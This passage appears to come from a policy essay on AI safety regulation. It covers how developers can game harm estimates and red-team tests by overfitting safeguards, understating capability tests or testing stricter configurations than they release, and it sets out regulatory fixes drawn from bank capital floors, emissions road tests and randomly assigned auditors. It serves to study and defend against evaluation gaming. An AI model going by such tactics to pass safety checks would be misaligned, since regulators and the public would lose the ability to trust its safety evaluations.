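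MLCommons publishes its test's attack categories, scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but withholds the attack prompts and the judge's design so that nobody can train a model just to get good scores from the judge. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. A regulator could likewise tell developers what it will test and how it will score the answers, and have an independent auditor check any that are disputed.

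Secret test prompts stop being secret once a regulator runs them on a model hosted on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every prompt. This is one reason Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, for which MLCommons can control who keeps the prompts. Most leading commercial models are available only through their developers. When a regulator tests one of these, it should assume that the developer can train on every attack used in the test.

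## Correcting each kind of gaming

A regulator that thinks a harm estimate is too low can recalculate it. In the invented example, the developer assumes two attempts a year by attackers who persist for six weeks, and files an estimate of about 8 deaths a year against a limit of 10. The regulator recalculates with five attempts and ten weeks, gets 51 deaths a year, and withholds approval until the safeguards delay attackers for 12.7 weeks instead of five.

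The developer will correctly reply that the regulator's numbers are guesses too. If the two sides argue over the numbers in every filing, the side with more analysts will tend to win, and that is usually the developer. This is a good reason to settle some inputs before anyone files.

### Standard assumptions about attackers

A regulator could publish one value each for the number of attempts, the attackers' persistence, the damage per success and the chance of success without AI, and let the developer supply only information about its own system. Developers could then no longer look for the most optimistic panel of experts.

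Bank regulators took a similar step after the financial crisis. A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026) explains that the final Basel III standards, agreed in 2017, ended the use of banks' own models for operational risk, the risk of losses from things like fraud and failed computer systems. Banks may still use their own models for credit risk, but the standards limit some of the inputs. For example, a bank may not estimate a company's chance of defaulting within a year at less than 0.05 per cent.

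The main danger is that an error in a standard input affects every developer at once. Suppose the regulator fixes persistence at ten weeks, and every developer builds safeguards that delay attackers for exactly the 12.7 weeks this requires. If attackers really persist for 15 weeks, uplift from each compliant system is about 35 deaths a year instead of 10. If they persist for only six weeks, a delay of about 7.2 weeks would have been enough, and developers have turned away legitimate users unnecessarily. When developers choose their own values, at least some of the honest errors are too high while others are too low.

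A developer may also know more than the regulator, since it can see how long banned users keep coming back. If the regulator let developers with evidence depart from a standard value, it would receive mostly evidence that lowers the estimate, because a developer whose records suggest a higher value, such as 15 weeks, has no reason to apply for an exception. The regulator would do better to collect the same records from every developer, whether or not they help the developer, and revise the standard for all of them.

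A standard figure for how many people attempt misuse would have to be revised quickly, because it could soon be out of date, for example after somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the chairs of the EU safety chapter recommend reviewing the Code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. That schedule makes sense for rules that companies have to plan around, but it could be too slow for this figure.

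### Adding a safety margin

A regulator can multiply the result by a safety factor instead of replacing the inputs. With a factor of three, the developer's 8 becomes 25 and fails. This is a reasonable way to allow for honest error, and the regulator doesn't have to work out which input is wrong.

The margin works less well against gaming, because the developer can anticipate it. If the developer lowers its guess about persistence again, from six weeks to four, its estimate falls to 2.6. Three times 2.6 is about 8, so the developer complies with the same safeguards as before. The margin therefore burdens only developers that are unwilling to shift their assumptions.

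The regulator could instead make the margin depend on the developer's record, as bank regulators did with the multiplier on trading losses. A developer whose forecasts of bans and public jailbreaks had been accurate might get a factor of two, and one whose forecasts had been far too optimistic might get five. An overly optimistic forecast today would then make the next approval harder. But this only works for events that happen often enough to check the forecasts against.

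### The output floor

Bank regulators also limit the total benefit a firm can get from its own model. Under Basel rules, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must hold capital of at least 8 per cent of that total. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* make a bank use whichever is higher, the total based on its approved models or 72.5 per cent of the total based on standard weights. The second figure is called the output floor.

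The committee illustrates the rule with an imaginary bank. Its figures have no unit, but they could be billions of euros.

| Risk-weighted assets | Bank's own approach | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Asset class A | 45 | 80 |
| Asset class B | 5 | 32 |
| Asset class C (not modelled) | 12 | 12 |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (not modelled) | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 72.5 per cent of 140, or 101.5. Since this is more than 76, the bank has to use it, and its minimum capital rises by a third, from about €6.1 billion to €8.1 billion. If the bank used more optimistic models to cut the total to 60, it would still need €8.1 billion.

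A harm target could have a floor too. The regulator calculates uplift using its standard assumptions about attackers and the developer's tested delay of five weeks, which gives 51. If the floor is 72.5 per cent of that figure, the developer's own estimate can't count as less than about 37, so filing an estimate of 8 no longer helps. To comply, the developer needs safeguards that delay attackers for at least 11.7 weeks. Under the standard assumptions alone it would need 12.7 weeks, so even the most favourable theory about attackers reduces the required delay by only one week.

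One weakness of the floor is that it applies only to the total, so a bank whose models gave a total of 110 could still lower the figure for the riskiest part of its business by 8.5 before reaching the floor. The imaginary bank's models put asset class B at less than a sixth of the standard figure, and the rule doesn't prohibit that in itself.

A bank at the floor also gets no reward for measuring risk well. If two borrowers have the same standard weight, the bank must hold the same capital against a loan to either, but the riskier one pays more interest. Similarly, a developer at the floor has little reason to study attackers.

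How well the floor works then depends on the standard approach. According to the preamble to the EU's rules, published on EUmonitor, the Basel Committee had found its earlier standard approach to credit risk not sensitive enough to risk. It revised the approach before basing the floor on it. An AI regulator would also have to get its standard assumptions roughly right before basing a floor on them.

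### How the floor has fared

Under the Basel timetable, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee), the floor started at 50 per cent in 2023 and rises to 72.5 per cent in 2028. Until then, supervisors may stop the floor from raising a bank's risk-weighted assets by more than 25 per cent. With that limit, the imaginary bank would use risk-weighted assets of 95 instead of 101.5.

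Few of the largest markets have kept to this. Panaversity's tutorial *Risk-Weighted Assets* puts the European Union's floor at 55 per cent in 2026, due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. A&O Shearman reports that Britain postponed its start to January 2027 to allow more time for US plans to become clearer.

American regulators propose to stop using banks' own models for credit risk. The largest American banks currently calculate their requirement twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and the stricter result applies, which amounts to a floor of 100 per cent. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that the March 2026 proposal would replace both calculations with a single, largely standardised one. Banks could still model market risk, and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that no 72.5 per cent floor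 would apply there. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a final vote by the end of the year.

Removing the models doesn't necessarily make the rules stricter. Holland & Knight estimates that the whole package reduces the capital the largest banks must hold by up to 4.8 per cent. A regulator that sets the standard inputs can set them low, and banks will lobby for that instead of adjusting their models.

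Europe is debating whether to weaken the floor before it is fully in force. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that the floor would raise banks' risk charges by 8 per cent on average by 2033. In its *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness of the banking sector*, the European Commission still calls the floor a backstop against "excessively low modelled capital requirements", but promises to assess its impact and review temporary relief for mortgages and for loans to companies without a credit rating. Making such relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033, according to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026).

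The American decision has made this harder because European banks compete with American ones that will have no such floor (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe’s next chore*). France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resist them (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). The Commission plans to propose banking reforms in the first quarter of 2027 (Vasques, 2026, *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment*).

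*Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports a serious argument from the French supervisor's deputy head, who says that repairs to the models themselves have already dealt with the differences between banks. In one such repair, the European Central Bank inspected about 200 models at 65 banks, and it announced in 2021 that its corrections had added around €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets. So a regulator can correct models one by one if it has the staff. A floor needs far fewer people, and inspectors on that scale are hard to imagine in AI regulation, where the chairs of the EU safety chapter were asking for a safety unit of 100 people in total.

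### Patching and retesting

The remedy for overfitted safeguards looks simpler. The developer patches the weaknesses that the testers found, and the testers check that the patches work. The choice of tests for this check matters a great deal.

Suppose 30 of 100 fresh attacks get past a system's safeguards. The regulator gives those 30 to the developer, who trains its classifier on them, and a week later none of them works. Accepting this as proof that the safeguards are fixed would repeat the original mistake, because the 30 attacks are now training data. Several different patches would block all 30, so the regulator needs other tests to tell which kind the developer made.

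| What the patch does | The same 30 attacks | Edited versions of them | 100 new attacks | Harmless requests in the same disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the exact attacks | None work | Most work | About 30 work | Answered |
| Blocks close relatives too | None work | Few work | Somewhat fewer than 30 work | Answered |
| Refuses anything that looks like an attack | None work | Few work | Those that look different work | Refused |
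| Improves the safeguards generally | None work | Few work | Few work | Answered |

Clymer and colleagues describe a version of the test in the third column. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variations and gives each to a different red-teamer, who continues from there. They aim to measure how well patching works when jailbreaks are too rare to give much data. A regulator could use the same method to find out whether an attacker can get around a patch by changing a few words. It can't show how the system handles an unrelated idea, so the regulator also needs the new attacks.

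Retesting also gives the developer more chances to pass by luck. In the earlier example, a system that let through 2 per cent of attacks, twice the limit, had a 6.5 per cent chance of passing a test of 500 attempts. Over ten tries, its chance of passing at least once rose to 49 per cent. The odds are the same whether the developer submits ten versions at once or the same weak system after each of ten useless patches. If the regulator requires two passes in a row, each with fresh attacks, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent per try and 4 per cent over ten tries. A good system that lets through 0.5 per cent of attacks would still pass both tests about 92 per cent of the time.

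This uses up attacks quickly, because the testers have to write a new set for each round. The developer should probably pay for the extra rounds, since it could avoid them by patching properly the first time.

### Restricting access until the retest

The public may be using a system with known weaknesses between the failed test and the successful retest. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer restricts access if it can't improve its safeguards within the month it is allowed. They also suggest that, before release, developers run drills in which staff practise responding to a new weakness.

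A developer can restrict access without switching the system off. It could make the classifiers stricter for a while and accept more complaints from biology students, or limit the risky subjects to customers whose identity it has checked. If a jailbreak works on everything and the possible harm is severe, suspending the system may be the only safe choice.

A restriction costs the developer money every day, so the developer has a reason to patch quickly. It also has a reason to patch narrowly, because blocking 30 known attacks takes less time than finding out why they worked. The restriction should therefore end when the system passes a new test, not when the developer reports fixing the listed attacks. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have relied on its last update to GPT-5.5's safeguards until the British institute had managed to check it.

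None of this works for a model whose weights the developer has published, because people who downloaded the model keep the old version whatever the regulator orders. The retest has to come before release. Clymer and colleagues leave such models out of their safety case, but mention the possible argument that these models make society better able to withstand attacks.

### What road tests changed

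Volkswagen's first response to its failed road tests was also a patch, but the cars still emitted too much. Changing the test was the more lasting correction. The European Union had been preparing an on-road emissions test before the scandal broke, and from September 2017 it required new types of car to pass it.

In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that 15 modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The new rules at first allowed 2.1 times the limit in the road test, and later 1.43 times, partly to account for errors in the portable instruments. Roadside measurements in European cities have since found much lower emissions from diesels approved under these rules than from earlier models that had met the same limit in the laboratory.

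The gap shrank a lot, though part of what remained became legal. The road test also counts only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer can still design a car to be cleanest within those ranges. And for years, most diesels on the road were older cars that had never had to pass the test.

An AI regulator could test models through ordinary customer accounts as a routine part of approval, rather than only when investigators are suspicious. It would also be able to get problems fixed faster than the car regulators could, because a developer can update a hosted model overnight for every user. Volkswagen's settlement in the United States gave it until 2019 to buy back or repair 85 per cent of the affected two-litre cars.

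### Auditors whom the firm doesn't choose

Many of these corrections need outside testers, and a developer that chooses and pays its testers can influence what they find. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

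Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Plants in the control group went on hiring auditors as before. For the others, four things changed:

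1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer paid them.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully about the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

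Emissions in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. This result matters most for AI regulation, because more accurate reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the back-checks. An AI regulator that wanted the same result would be wise to copy all the changes. It could collect a fee from developers, assign red teams from an approved list, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

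Clymer and colleagues already offer a partial fix. Their red-teamers own no shares in the developer and earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the others. But the developer still hires the red-teamers and decides who has done badly, and bonuses don't reduce their dependence on its goodwill for access.

Back-checks would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where very different readings from the same chimney in the same month would probably mean that at least one engineer had made a mistake or lied. If a second red team finds a jailbreak that the first missed, the second team may just have had a better idea. The regulator could learn more from a pattern over many tests, such as a team that rarely finds anything when it tests developers that might hire it for other work. With few developers and few skilled red teams, such a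 pattern would take years to appear.

### What a regulator can order

These remedies require legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If that evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they also apply to developers that supply misleading information or refuse access.

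These powers cover most of the corrections described here. The Commission can obtain a working copy of a harm model and recalculate it, and it can keep a model off the market until the developer has fixed its safeguards. Before ordering a restriction, the Commission may start a discussion with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A promise to pass a fresh retest would be a natural candidate.

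California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a limit on harm or a required score for resisting attacks, and it gives no agency the power to approve models before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

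For companies that earn billions, a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a release by even a week. The American laws work mainly by making developers put claims in writing, so that somebody can later show if one was false.

### Opinion or false statement

How hard that is to show depends on the kind of claim. "We expect attackers to give up after six weeks", for example, is an opinion about people nobody has observed. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer backed by one respectable expert has a good chance of qualifying for this exemption.

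An opinion can still be misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion if it doesn't really hold that opinion, or if it leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect. If a developer had asked three panels about persistence and filed only the lowest answer, the six-week figure might be defensible, but the claim "experts advised us" would be misleading. Proving this would require the discarded answers, which is another reason to make developers keep them.

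If a developer says it tested the system that customers use but tested a version with stricter classifiers, it has made a false statement of fact, and comparing the two configurations can prove it. Volkswagen's guilty plea included a charge of importing cars by means of false statements about their compliance with emission limits.

Even here the developer may have an explanation. Some European carmakers programmed their emission controls to work fully only within a temperature range, in one case between 15 and 33°C, and argued that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this argument can't justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions. A developer might similarly argue that customers get looser classifiers because the strict ones were too slow.

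Emissions law makes such cases easier because it defines the forbidden device by what it does. In the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer may not fit a system that makes emission controls less effective in normal use, apart from a few listed exceptions. The authorities don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. An AI rule could likewise forbid any undisclosed difference that makes the released safeguards weaker than the tested ones. Anthropic's contractor platforms, which ran without classifiers by mistake, would probably have broken such a rule. It would therefore make sense to require that every breach be corrected and to reserve large penalties for concealment.

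### Using both targets together

Clymer and colleagues' method feeds the evasion time measured in tests into the harm model. A regulator could turn this method into a rule by fixing the assumptions about attackers and testing the rest.

If the regulator fixes the attacker inputs, the developer can't game them, but it has more reason to game the inputs that remain. Suppose the regulator in the invented example fixes attempts at five a year, persistence at ten weeks, damage at 1,000 deaths per successful attempt, the ceiling on an attacker's chance of success at 10 per cent, and k without AI at 190 weeks. The developer still reports the delay its safeguards cause and k with the unsafeguarded assistant, which comes from tests of the model's abilities. A higher k means that the assistant helps attackers less. The true values are still five weeks for the delay and 30 weeks for k, so true uplift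 is 51 in every row.

| What happens in the tests | Reported k with AI (weeks) | Reported delay (weeks) | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 30 | 5 | 51 |
| The safeguards are overfitted to the red team's attacks | 30 | 12.7 | 10 |
| The capability tests understate what the model can do | 77 | 5 | 10 |
| A little of both | 45 | 9.5 | 10 |

The last row is the most worrying, because neither error is very large. A regulator that improved its red-teaming but left the capability tests to the developer would move the problem from the second row towards the third. Regulators should therefore strengthen both kinds of test together.

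It could also set a minimum delay that applies regardless of the harm model's results. With a minimum of ten weeks, for example, the third row would fail even though its reported uplift is within the limit. The fourth would also fail, but narrowly, and a developer could meet the minimum by overfitting its safeguards a little more.

For most inputs, the choice between fixing and testing depends on whether the input describes the attackers or the product.

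| Input | Fix or test | How |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Fix | Expert panel, using records from all developers |
| Damage per successful attempt | Fix | Expert panel, with a separate estimate for the worst cases |
| Attackers' persistence | Fix | Expert panel, using records of banned users who return |
| Success without AI | Fix | Controlled trials that all developers share |
| Success with the unsafeguarded model | Test | Capability tests and trials by outsiders |
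| Requests an attacker makes per week | Test | Observation in the same trials |
| Evasion time | Test | Fresh attacks on the released system |
| Attackers and routes to harm | Fix a minimum list | Developers must add any others they find |
| Users who bypass the safeguards | Test | Identical prompts sent through every route to the model |

The conversion from expert time to novice time fits neither column well. It is needed because red-teamers are usually experts, while the harm model is about novices. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to get past the safeguards, which is one week for somebody who can spare 20 hours a week. If a novice takes five times as long, the delay is five weeks and uplift is 51. If the developer argues that a novice takes 13 times as long, the delay is 13 weeks, uplift falls to 9, and the developer complies without improving its safeguards.

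Clymer and colleagues avoid this by using the red team's time unadjusted, because they argue that red-teamers are at least as good as novices. In the example, that gives a delay of one week and an uplift of about 88, which is safe but may be far too strict. A regulator that wanted a more accurate ratio could give novices and experts the same safeguards to attack and publish the result for every developer to use. The trial would need fairly patient volunteers, because novices who quit after two days would show only that the delay is longer than that.
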